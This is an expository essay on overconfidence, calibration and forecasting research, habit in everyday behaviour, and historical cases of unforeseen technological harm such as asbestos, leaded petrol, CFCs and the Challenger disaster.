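People also overrate how well they understand machines. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this error the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener. Next they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, they gave lower ratings than at first.

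Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, note that the illusion was much smaller for facts and stories, and absent for procedures such as cooking pasta. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, found the illusion in children as young as seven or eight. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses one possible cause, which is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know which button to press and isn't interested in radio waves.

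The test compares two ratings by the same person, and the second may not be accurate. People might also lower a rating just because they are asked the same question twice. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, checked this in three experiments with 240, 327 and 264 people. In the second and third, some participants copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings also fell, and in the second experiment the drop was about half as large as among participants who wrote explanations. Explaining therefore does lower ratings, but studies without such a comparison group probably exaggerate the effect.

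Meyers and colleagues also found that people who tried to explain one thing lowered their ratings of how well they understood other things. After trying to explain a helicopter, they thought they knew less about zips, and in the third experiment the effect carried over between subjects as different as machines, weather and economic policy. Failing to explain something may make people doubt their knowledge in general. If so, the lower ratings for zips don't show that people noticed a specific gap in their understanding of zips.

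Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that people held less extreme views on a policy after trying to explain how it works. Crawford and Ruscio tried to reproduce this in samples of 306, 405 and 343 people. Their paper, *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, reports that none of the key effects was statistically significant. People may support a policy just as strongly after learning that they understand it less well than they thought.

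A shallow understanding is often enough for everyday control. A cook can open a tin without knowing how the can opener's gears mesh, and needs that knowledge only when the opener jams. The illusion therefore seems most likely to mislead people about their ability to correct faults, because an owner who thinks she understands a machine may also think she could repair it. Groups can compensate for shallow understanding by sharing the work. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, argues that even professional scientists may have patchy explanations, and that science succeeds because they learn to draw on what other people know.

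### Selected questions and random error

Some psychologists think much of the overconfidence in these tests comes from the tests themselves. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting argued in 1991 that researchers had chosen misleading questions. Suppose a person assumes that a country's best-known city is its capital. If this works for 80% of countries and the person is 80% sure of each answer, they will be perfectly calibrated on a random sample of countries. But quiz writers like surprising answers, so they will ask about Australia, Turkey and Brazil, and the person will look badly overconfident. Moore and Healy agree that people show less overconfidence when researchers draw questions at random from a familiar subject, partly because such a sample includes more easy questions.

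Erev, Wallsten and Budescu pointed to random error in 1994. Suppose a woman's underlying judgement is perfectly calibrated, and equal numbers of her answers deserve a confidence of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. When she reports her confidence, however, she is equally likely to be 10 points too low, exactly right or 10 points too high.

| Confidence she reports | Confidence these answers deserve | Share that are right |
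|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% or 70% | 65% |
| 70% | 60%, 70% or 80% | 70% |
| 80% | 70%, 80% or 90% | 80% |
| 90% | 80% or 90% | 85% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |

Someone whose average confidence and average accuracy are both 75% can still look overconfident when she is very sure and underconfident when she is unsure. Sorting people by skill causes a similar problem. The least skilled people are known to overrate themselves most, but *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that some of this comes from regression to the mean, and that researchers still dispute how much.

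Random error could also explain part of Friedman's results. It would make extreme answers at both ends of the scale less accurate than they look, so officials would improve their scores by toning down their answers even if they had no bias. But it cannot easily explain why officials tended to believe whatever statement they were asked about, which is a different fault from being too sure in general. For 280 questions, half of the officials saw a statement, for example that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and the other half saw its opposite. The two average probabilities should add up to about 100%, even with random errors, which would largely cancel out, but they added up to 110%.

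Tests with 90% ranges avoid the sorting problem because everyone aims for the same confidence on every question. Moore and Healy's students gave a probability for each possible quiz score, and the ranges that held about 90% of their probability contained the actual score 73% of the time. The shortfall appeared on easy, medium and hard quizzes, so hard questions alone do not explain it. Students were most overprecise before taking a quiz, when they had the least information. Only 55% of their ranges contained the score then, compared with 86% afterwards.

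The gap between confidence and accuracy depends on how researchers ask. In one comparison, people's 80% ranges contained the true value 39% of the time when they gave a whole range at once, and 57% when they named the low and high ends separately. Sometimes the gap disappears or reverses. For chance events with known odds, *Wide of the Mark* reports that people spread their probabilities too widely. In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), people gave ranges that should have contained the answer half the time. The ranges contained it 54.6% of the time for a random number, 46.6% for political questions and 42.0% for questions about people's own performance. When people judged AI-generated videos in *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), their average certainty exceeded their accuracy by only about one percentage point.

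The statistical objections therefore do not account for all overprecision, at least when people estimate quantities they know imperfectly, but a figure such as "90% sure, 57% right" does not measure how inflated anyone's beliefs are. The cause matters less to someone who has to act on advice. A minister whose advisers are right 57% of the time when they say they are 90% sure should discount their stated confidence, whether they are biased or merely erratic.

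Discounting estimates can also go wrong. Antler and Bachi (*Naive calibration*, 2026) consider a company that checks past estimates against results but has records only of the projects it carried out. It chose those projects because their estimates were high, and some were high by luck, so the records make the estimates look too optimistic even if they were unbiased across all proposals.

Suppose projects cost 0.4 and earn anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, and that half of the estimates are exactly right and half are random numbers from the same range. A company that understood this would accept any project with an estimate above 0.3, since a project estimated at 0.3 earns 0.4 on average. A company that instead subtracts the average error in its own records ends up subtracting 0.13 from every estimate and rejecting everything estimated below 0.53. It turns down many good projects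 because it is correcting for optimism its estimators never had.

### Training, teams and feedback

The best evidence that people can improve comes from the Good Judgment Project, which entered a forecasting tournament run by a research agency of the US intelligence services. More than 2,000 volunteers made nearly a million forecasts about world politics. Barbara Mellers and her colleagues randomly assigned some volunteers to about an hour of online training and some to teams. The training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, and to average several estimates. Team members shared information and debated their reasoning. Both training and teamwork improved the forecasts.

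The researchers also put the top 2% of forecasters from the first year into elite teams. If these "superforecasters" had merely been lucky, their accuracy should have fallen towards the average, but it stayed high.

Over three years, the forecasters' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, and training and teamwork together cut this to about one point. The error was larger among the most confident forecasts. Friedman cites an analysis of the same project in which events that people thought 95% likely happened about 85% of the time. The forecasters were volunteers and could revise their forecasts as news came in, which may be why they did so much better than Friedman's officials.

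Brief training can help. Friedman gave a randomly chosen half of one group of officials a page explaining that earlier participants had been overconfident, which they read in two minutes on average. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, and almost all of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. They still did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. Each official took the survey only once, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted. The same page might well worsen the scores of people like the Canadian analysts, who were already too cautious.

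Feedback alone does not always make people better at judging their own accuracy. Moore and Healy's students learned their own score and the other person's after every quiz, but over 18 quizzes they got no better at estimating either. This fits Moore and Healy's theory that people already make reasonable use of poor information and so have little to learn from feedback. The professional economists stayed overprecise despite years of published results. The tournament forecasters also saw their scores, but the experiments did not measure the effect of this separately.

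Most tournament questions closed within months, so a forecaster could learn from hundreds of results in a few years. An official who predicts the effects of a new chemical over thirty years may retire before finding out whether any of those predictions were right.

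## Field studies of how much behaviour is habit

Calibration tests concern judgements that people stop to make. Much everyday behaviour involves no fresh judgement, because people repeat what they did the last time they were in the same situation. Psychologists have estimated how much behaviour is habitual by interrupting people during ordinary days and asking what they are doing. Some have also compared people's explanations of their behaviour with what actually predicts it.

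### How habits form

A habit is a learned link between a setting and an action. *Do people rely more on habits when sleepy?* (McLaurin, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of having a beer after coming home from work. At first the person decides to have one, but each repetition strengthens the link until coming home is enough to produce the impulse. Psychologists call such a trigger a cue. It can be a place, a time of day or whatever the person did just before. A stable setting matters as much as repetition, because someone who drinks just as much beer in different places and at different hours has no single cue to link with drinking.

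Habit can affect how an action starts and how it is carried out. In *habitual instigation*, a cue starts the action without a decision, as when a driver who means to go to the shops on Saturday finds herself on the road to the office. In *habitual execution*, a person carries out an action without much thought once it has started. A father may think hard about whether to drive a sick child to hospital, then change gear all the way there without noticing. Habitual instigation is relevant to whether people choose what they do, while habitual execution mostly frees their attention for other things.

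### How often habit starts an action

People remember poorly what they did without paying attention. Researchers therefore use experience sampling, which means asking people many times a day what they are doing right then.

*How habitual is everyday life?* (Rebar, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) sampled the behaviour of 105 adults in the UK and Australia. For a week, participants received six text messages a day at random times and had 30 minutes to answer each one. They described what they had been doing and rated how far they had started it "automatically" and "without thinking", and how automatically they were carrying it out. They also reported whether it fitted a plan or goal. They sent 3,755 reports, about 85% of the possible total. Participants had started 65% of the behaviours out of habit and carried out 88% habitually, and 76% matched an intention.

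The 88% figure is less remarkable than it sounds because nearly everything an adult does would count as habitually executed. According to the website Silicon Canals, an action qualified if habit made any part of it smoother. For example, a jogger watching for the next turn on an unfamiliar route still moves her legs without thinking about them.

The 65% figure should also be read with caution, because Rebar and colleagues converted ratings of habitual instigation into yes or no, counting mild and strong agreement alike. McLaurin and colleagues, who evidently used the same reports, give an average rating of 4.34 on a scale from 1 to 7, only slightly above the midpoint.

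The large number of reports also makes the estimate look more precise than it is, because reports from the same person resemble one another. McLaurin and colleagues found that differences between people accounted for 28% of the variation in habit ratings, and differences between moments for the rest. With about 36 reports per person, a standard correction divides the number of reports by 1 + (35 × 0.28), or about 10.8. The 3,755 reports therefore carry about as much information as 350 independent ones, which gives a margin of error of roughly five percentage points. That margin doesn't account for any bias in who took part. The researchers recruited through social media, and 71% of the participants were women.

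Earlier studies gave lower figures. For *Habits in Everyday Life* (2002), Wood, Quinn and Kashy gave students at Texas A&M University a watch that chimed every hour and asked them to write down what they were doing, thinking and feeling.

| | Wood and colleagues, first diary study | Wood and colleagues, second diary study | Rebar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 70 students | 209 students | 105 adults |
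| Period | One day | Two days | Seven days |
| What counted as habit | Done almost daily, usually in the same place | Done almost daily, usually in the same place | Started automatically, by the person's own rating |
| Share of behaviour | 35% | 43% | 65% |

The two diary studies' results differ partly because students in the first could list only one behaviour at each chime, while those in the second listed everything they were doing, including things they had hardly noticed. *Habits a repeat performance* (Neal, Wood and Quinn, 2006) puts the share of behaviour that is habit at about 45% across diary studies of students and other adults.

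The gap between these figures and 65% is probably due mainly to different definitions of habit. If a student argues with herself every morning about whether to attend a lecture but always goes, Wood and colleagues would count this as a habit because she does it daily in the same place. Rebar and colleagues would not, because she deliberates first. But they would count a man looking at his phone whenever a conversation flags, which Wood and colleagues would exclude because he does it in different places. The higher figure is therefore not evidence that people act more by habit than they did in 2002. It may also include automatic reactions that people did not learn by repetition, since participants were not asked how often they had done the same thing before.

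Wood and colleagues checked whether frequent behaviour in a stable place involved less thought. Students were thinking about something else 60% of the time during habits in the first study and 51% in the second, compared with 29% and 36% during other behaviour. Habits might be easier activities, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only driving and watching television, which students did sometimes by habit and sometimes not. Students were thinking about something else 64% of the time when they did these things by habit and 46% of the time otherwise.

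Most habits in the first study (79%) were simple activities, such as driving or cooking, that need little adjustment to new information. In the second study, washing and dressing were habits 88% of the time, compared with 32% for school work.

### How people explain what they do

Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, tested whether people know that they act by habit this often.

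Researchers asked 112 American college students what made them drink coffee. According to USC Dornsife's *Wake up and smell the habit*, an account from the researchers' own university, the students rated tiredness as about twice as important as habit. The researchers then recorded the students' coffee drinking and tiredness every two hours for a week. The students drank more coffee when they were tired, but habit had an equally strong influence.

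The other study was an online experiment with 809 adults. Participants first recalled a happy, unhappy or neutral memory, which was meant to alter their mood. They then practised pressing a left-hand and a right-hand key many times. Finally, the researchers asked whether they would help by doing some extra trials, and they answered yes or no by pressing one of the same keys. People who had practised the "no" key more were more likely to refuse than people who had practised both keys equally. Practice affected participants' answers much more than mood did, but they mainly attributed their answers to their mood.

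*Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* reports that participants made the same mistake both when they could earn a reward for accuracy and when they explained other people's behaviour, so vanity is unlikely to be the whole cause. In *To break unhealthy habits, stop obsessing over willpower*, Wood and Mazar suggest that people find habit an unsatisfying explanation, so they look for one that gives them a reason.

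This finding matters more to the question of control than the share of behaviour that is habit, because it compares what people believe causes their actions with what actually does. People who are wrong about the cause can choose the wrong remedy. Suppose a student drinks coffee on 90% of mornings when she is tired and 80% of mornings when she is rested. Sleeping better would reduce the chance of a cup by only ten percentage points. If she thinks she drinks coffee because she is tired, she may expect a reduction of fifty points and go to bed early for weeks with little result. She has overestimated how much she can control her coffee drinking through sleep, and moving the coffee machine out of the kitchen might work better.

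The coffee study concerns real behaviour, but people who like coffee both drink it often and form stronger habits, so habit strength may partly reflect liking. The experiment avoids this problem because the researchers controlled how much people practised each key. However, a key press learned in one session is very different from a habit of being unhelpful. Participants also had no obvious reason to suspect the keys, so they may have been wrong more because the cause was well hidden than because they were reluctant to admit to habit. In the coffee study, students underrated habit even though it was an obvious possible cause.

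The two-to-one ratio is not an exact measure of the students' error, because they rated importance while the researchers measured how well each factor predicted coffee drinking. A factor's predictive power depends on how much it varies between students. If every student had an equally strong habit, habit strength would predict none of the differences between them, even if habit caused most of their coffee drinking.

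People do not always overlook habit. De Houwer (2019), in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, observes that people often mention habits when they explain what they do. Participants in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* predicted that a character who had taken the same route many times would be more likely to ignore a new shortcut, although on the whole they expected people to plan. When Wood and colleagues asked students why they had done the things in their diaries, the students gave more weight to the time being right (3.25 on a scale from 1 to 5) and to the situation (3.17) than to something about themselves, such as liking the activity (2.61). Saying that it was the right time is close to naming a cue, so people may recognise the circumstances that prompt a habit more readily than they accept "habit" as an explanation.

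People do not seem to feel that they are losing control when they act by habit. In the second diary study, students felt less stressed, helpless and out of control while performing only habits, averaging 1.51 on a five-point scale compared with 1.59 at other times. The difference is tiny, but its direction means that people can't rely on feeling out of control to notice when they have stopped deciding.

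### Habits that serve people's goals

People may still be exercising control when they act by habit. In the study by Rebar and colleagues, 46% of behaviours were both started by habit and intended. Young's *How much of our life is lived on autopilot?* (2025) reports that only about a sixth were habitual from start to finish and did not fit the person's goals. CQUniversity's *Habit drives most daily actions, research reveals* (2025) gives the example of someone who switches from cereal to overnight oats. This takes effort on the first few mornings and none after a few months, but the person is still eating the breakfast they chose.

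In the University of Surrey's *Our actions are dictated by "autopilot", not choice, finds new study* (2025), 46% of behaviours were both intended and started by habit. The article takes this overlap to suggest that people form habits that support their goals and often disrupt those that don't. The figure alone is weak evidence for this. Habit started 65% of behaviours and 76% were intended, so if the two were unrelated, about 49% would be both. Behaviours started by habit were usually intended, but somewhat less often than other behaviours (about 71% compared with about 86%).

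Even the 71% may be too high. Participants reported whether they had a plan or goal, and someone could say yes because of a general wish to keep the house clean, without having planned to wipe the table just then. Mazar and Wood's results also suggest that people credit their intentions for actions that habit started. Automaticity ratings have a similar weakness, since people must describe something that happens with little awareness. McLaurin and colleagues reply that people can report its symptoms, such as having started without thinking. That seems reasonable, but the symptoms don't establish what caused the action. De Houwer points out that researchers who define a habit as an action that no goal produces must somehow show that no goal was involved.

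A study of exercise that Wood and Mazar describe gives better evidence that habits can serve goals. On days when people strongly intended to exercise, those with strong and weak exercise habits were about equally active. When intentions were weaker, those with strong habits were more active. The habit made them more likely to reach a goal they had set earlier, and reliability is part of control. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) reach a compatible conclusion from studies of slips, in which people do the usual thing by mistake. In their view, habits come to mind whatever a person's current goal is, but can work alongside it.

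The main drawback of habits is that they make behaviour harder to correct. A habit continues when circumstances change, because the cue is still there. Wood and colleagues cite research on regular blood donors, whose willingness to give blood again apparently did not fall when they saw other donors faint. That habit was useful to hospitals, but the same persistence would keep a technician using an old procedure after an equipment upgrade had made it unsafe.

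### From making coffee to deploying a technology

Habits form through repetition in a stable setting, and large decisions about technology rarely involve either. A government that licenses a new chemical, or a company that releases a new AI system, faces a choice that differs from earlier ones and usually takes months. Several people have to agree, and at least some of them will ask for reasons. The diary studies therefore can't show that anyone makes such decisions out of habit.

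These studies are more informative about people's daily use of technology. Screen time made up 17% of the behaviours that participants reported to Rebar and colleagues. Among the students' entries for entertainment, news and information, which included using the internet, 54% were habits. Habit may explain why people keep using a device long after they first chose it, but it cannot explain why they tried it, since nobody has a habit of using something new. Some work with machines also meets the conditions for habit. An operator who approves a system's recommendations hundreds of times a day may stop weighing each one, which could contribute to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Diaries of individual behaviour cannot test the separate claim that technology makes whole societies routine.

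Organisational routines resemble habits. They are repeated patterns of action involving several people, such as the steps a firm follows to hire staff or approve a product. Martha Feldman's *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change* (2000) reports a four-year study of such routines in the student housing department of a large American university. Staff kept changing the routines, even though they recurred every year in much the same setting. For example, staff used to inspect rooms for damage after students moved out, and parents often ended up with the bill. Staff wanted students to take responsibility, so they began inspecting rooms while the students were still there.

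When a person acts from habit, the action depends less on their reasons for it. In the housing department, people discussed the routine, disliked its results and had the authority to change it. An organisation can therefore examine its own repeated behaviour, as a coffee drinker seldom does. One department doesn't show how often organisations do this, and conditions there were favourable because staff saw the results within weeks and could try again the next year. A company may use the same approval procedure for its tenth product as for the first nine, but if the tenth is a new kind of technology whose harms take years to appear, staff won't learn from the earlier results that the procedure needs changing.

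## Historical cases of technologies and their unforeseen harms

Historians can follow a decision about technology for decades and compare what people expected with what happened. Many of the decisions they study caused harm that surprised the people responsible. Sometimes nobody could have predicted the harm, but in other cases somebody did, and those with the power to act disagreed, delayed or ignored the warning.

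### Why consequences surprise people

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert Merton gave five reasons why actions have unforeseen consequences. The simplest is *ignorance*. When Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators in 1928, nobody knew what these gases would do in the upper atmosphere. For Merton, ignorance also included things that people could find out but don't, because they have to act before they have time to learn everything relevant.

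A second reason is *error*. Merton thought people too readily assume that what has worked before will go on working, and he connected this with habit. Midgley had earlier put lead in petrol, and in May 1925 he said its defence would rest largely on field experience, The World reported in *Says Best Proof of Ethyl Gas Lies in Record of Use* (1925). But two years of sales without obvious poisonings are weak evidence that a poison that builds up slowly is safe.

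People may also want the intended result so much that they don't consider any other, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Kovarik reports in *Ethyl* (2005) that Midgley calculated in 1923 that leaded petrol could earn about $36 million a year. *Basic values* can have the same effect when people feel bound to act regardless of the consequences. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive, called it an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether industry should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. He also stood to profit, so his values are hard to separate from his interests.

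Merton's last reason is the *self-defeating prediction*, a public forecast that fails because it changes people's behaviour. In the 1990s, programmers warned that computers which stored years as two digits would break down in 2000. Organisations spent heavily on repairs and little went wrong, but that outcome alone doesn't show whether the repairs prevented failures or the warning was wrong. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the bug was later a candidate for a study of needless precautions.

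Of these five, only error necessarily involves a false belief. A chemist who knows he can't predict what a gas will do isn't overestimating his control. Merton also warned against trusting people's later accounts of their aims, which they may have revised, like a rider who falls off his horse and says he was simply dismounting.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge used the motor car to illustrate a general problem he called the dilemma of control. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his best-known statement of it: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive.

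People know little about a new technology's effects because many of them appear only at scale. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, a young technology is still changing, and its effects become evident as people deploy it widely and build other things around it. A few hundred leaking refrigerators would not have measurably damaged the ozone layer. Changing a technology later becomes expensive because people adapt to it. Manufacturers design products that need it, workers learn to repair it and towns come to depend on the jobs it provides.

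A government can fail to prevent a technology's harms even when it knows how ignorant it is and doesn't overestimate its control. Suppose a new chemical has a 2% chance of causing harm worth 100. Banning it in the first year would cost 5 but prevent an expected harm of only 2, so the government allows it. Thirty years later, everyone knows the chemical is harmful, but half the damage is done and a ban would now cost 60 to prevent the remaining 50. The government still doesn't ban it, and society loses 100 when it could have lost 5.

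The dilemma describes only a tendency. People sometimes learn of a technology's harms early, and some established technologies are easy to replace.

### Asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs

The European Environment Agency, an EU body that collects environmental information, published volumes of such cases in 2001 and 2013. The *Conclusions* to the first volume distinguish harms that regulators could not have foreseen from harms that occurred after regulators ignored clear warnings. The three cases below differ in this respect.

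| | Asbestos in Britain | Leaded petrol in the US | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 1898 | 1922 | 1974 |
| Accepted proof | 1930 (lung scarring), 1955 (lung cancer), 1964 (mesothelioma) | 1965 (contamination), 1979 (harm to children) | 1985–1988 |
| Effective action | Complete ban in 1999 | Off the market by 1986 | Treaty in 1987, end of production in rich countries by 1996 |
| Years from warning to effective action | 101 | 64 | 13 to the treaty, 22 to the end of production |
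| Main failure | Correction | Influence, then correction | Foresight |

Large-scale mining of asbestos began in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. The next year a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw an asbestos worker who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. Gee and Greenberg note in *Asbestos* that nobody checked the story. A government inquiry heard Murray's evidence in 1906 but did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease, perhaps because Murray also said that factories were now trying to control the dust.

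The officials had some excuse. *Too little, too late*, a history of the first British asbestos regulations, points out that the disease developed slowly and resembled tuberculosis, and that inspectors did not see the sick workers who had left the industry. By 1918, however, insurance companies in the United States and Canada knew enough about the danger to refuse to insure asbestos workers. In 1930 two British inspectors published a study of 363 workers. A quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and the share rose to 66% among those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more. The true share was probably higher, since the study left out people who had already quit because of illness.

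Britain introduced the world's first dust regulations for asbestos factories in 1931. But inspectors brought only two prosecutions under them in the next 37 years, and the rules did not cover people who used asbestos elsewhere, such as insulation workers. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that workers with at least 20 years' exposure had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. Five years later, researchers in South Africa traced 45 of 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare and deadly cancer, to earlier contact with asbestos. Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985 and white asbestos in 1999.

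Britain's 1931 asbestos regulations were hard to evaluate because lung cancer took 20 to 25 years to develop. No one could tell until the 1950s whether the conditions of 1931 were safe for workers who had known no others. By then factories had changed their equipment again, so any bad result seemed to apply only to past conditions. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". A study of workers from the regulated parts of one factory, presented at a conference in 1964, supported the view that the special dangers to life had possibly gone completely. The study is unusually good evidence of a positive gap between believed and actual control, because it records what people believed at the time. A ban could not help people who had already breathed the dust, and deaths from mesothelioma in Britain were expected to peak 50 to 60 years after asbestos imports did.

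In 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect in busy streets and seriously threaten public health. When the service asked General Motors about this, the company's Thomas Midgley replied that it had considered the matter very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead. In 1924 about a dozen workers died making the additive, and several cities and states stopped sales.

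Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes the federal conference on leaded petrol in May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. The committee had seven months, studied 252 people and found no good grounds for a ban. But it warned that longer exposure might still prove harmful and said the investigation must continue.

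The Public Health Service never carried out the long-term studies of leaded petrol, and for the next 40 years the industry paid for nearly all the research. Official confidence grew anyway. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol, which it declared entirely safe for the public. The scientists of 1926 had judged the limits of their knowledge well, but institutions passed on their conclusion without the caveats, and the government behaved as if the question had been settled.

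The industry's beliefs are harder to establish. Its representatives said publicly that no other additive would work, but Midgley had driven to a 1921 engineers' meeting on petrol blended with 30% alcohol. Alcohol was more expensive than lead, a penny's worth of which treated a gallon. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to Ethyl, publicly vouched for the product's safety but privately agreed with a colleague who wanted to keep lead away from the public. These assurances are poor evidence that anyone overestimated their control, because they show only what people wanted others to believe.

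The industry's case rested largely on Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist it employed, who argued that lead in the body was natural and harmless below a certain level. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson reported that the Northern Hemisphere's atmosphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Kehoe had taken the lead levels of people already exposed to pollution as normal. The Oxford Lead Symposium credits a careful 1979 study by Herbert Needleman and colleagues with providing convincing evidence that even low levels of lead harm children. By then American refiners were already selling less lead, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that car makers had begun fitting in 1975 to reduce other pollutants. Average blood-lead levels closely followed the decline in lead sales, according to *Lead in petrol* (1990).

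Wilson and Horrocks's *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* describes how New Zealand took more than two decades to remove lead from petrol despite evidence of harm from its own researchers. Worldwide sales of leaded petrol ended in July 2021, when service stations in Algeria stopped selling it, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021).

CFCs are the clearest failure of foresight of the three. They were popular because they hardly react with anything, which made them much safer in home refrigerators than the toxic or flammable gases they replaced. The same stability lets them drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light, and a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Toxicity tests in 1928 could not have revealed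 this. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked it out in 1974, when CFCs had been in use for more than 40 years.

Only CFCs fit the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, which is that a technology's harms are hard to foresee while the technology is still easy to change. Within 20 years of the first large mines opening, inspectors suspected that asbestos was harmful. Scientists objected to leaded petrol when a ban would have removed one young company's product from the market. In both cases the authorities could have acted while change was still fairly easy, but they did not.

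### The Space Shuttle

Historical records seldom include a numerical estimate of risk to compare with the outcome, but those of the Space Shuttle do. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. In his appendix to its report, he wrote that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. He observed that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

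The shuttles flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. NASA lost two, Challenger and Columbia, or one in every 67.5 flights.

| Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Probability of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 0.00135 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 1.35 | 39% |

Two accidents are too few to estimate the true risk precisely. The 95% confidence interval, about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19, includes the engineers' estimate and excludes the managers' by a wide margin. NASA later put the risk of the early flights at roughly 1 in 10. If that is right, the 24 flights before the Challenger accident had about an 8% chance of all succeeding.

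Those successes misled the managers. On several earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. In one case it had burned a third of the way through a ring, and managers described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to burn at all, so the damage showed that something was wrong. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold, but their managers overruled them.

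NASA therefore had foresight, because its engineers saw the danger, and influence, because it could have postponed the launch. The managers may not have believed their own figure. Feynman thought they might have exaggerated it to protect the agency's funding. But they put a schoolteacher on board, which suggests that at least some of them thought the shuttle was safe. If so, they showed extreme overprecision, an error made by NASA's leaders rather than by everyone in the organisation.

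Official estimates do not always fail so clearly. In 1975 the Rasmussen report, a US government study of nuclear reactors, put the chance of an accident like the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor-year. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* criticises the study for leaving out human error, among other things. But over 500 reactor-years, the study's range implies between 0.02 and 2 expected accidents. One accident in the early years is therefore evidence against the lowest probabilities in the range, but it does not refute the estimate as a whole.

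### Harms that people corrected

After 1974, governments dealt with CFCs much faster than they had dealt with asbestos or lead. The University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's* gives the sequence. The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, and the European Community agreed on a voluntary production limit in 1979. In 1985 Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits CFC production, in September 1987. Scientists were still establishing that CFCs had caused the Antarctic loss, and the proof was generally accepted slightly after the treaty was signed.

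The original treaty required only a 50% cut, which would not have been enough. But its designers had made it easy to tighten, and by 1992 governments had agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 1996. NIWA (2025) attributes the treaty's success to this stepwise approach, a grace period for developing countries, an agreed timetable and the alarming discovery of the ozone hole. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs and could sell the replacements, which also helped.

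The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate of 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts avoided through the Montreal Protocol. In 2022 the UN's scientific panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. Even this successful correction will have taken almost 80 years from the treaty to full recovery, because CFCs stay in the air for decades.

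In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, Farman attributed the world's escape from worse ozone loss to "good fortune rather than good judgement". A 1995 Nobel lecture by the chemist Paul Crutzen supports this view. Atom for atom, bromine is almost 100 times as destructive to ozone as chlorine, and Crutzen argued that if industry had used bromine compounds in refrigerators instead of chlorine compounds, the world could have faced a catastrophic ozone hole in the 1970s, before anyone knew what to look for. Chemists in the 1930s had no more reason to foresee that danger than the damage chlorine compounds caused.

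Aviation is a better example of human control over technology, because flying has kept getting safer for decades. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimates that a passenger's risk of dying in an accident or attack fell from about 1 in 350,000 per boarding between 1968 and 1977 to 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a decline by a factor of about 39.

Engineers have made air travel safer without foreseeing every fault. The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner, and two of them broke up in flight in early 1954. Britain grounded the plane, and investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly changed the pressure inside to imitate flights. The fuselage split within months because fatigue had cracked the metal. Other manufacturers used the lesson in their own designs. Pilots and mechanics now also report near-misses in confidence,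 so airlines can fix many faults before anybody dies.

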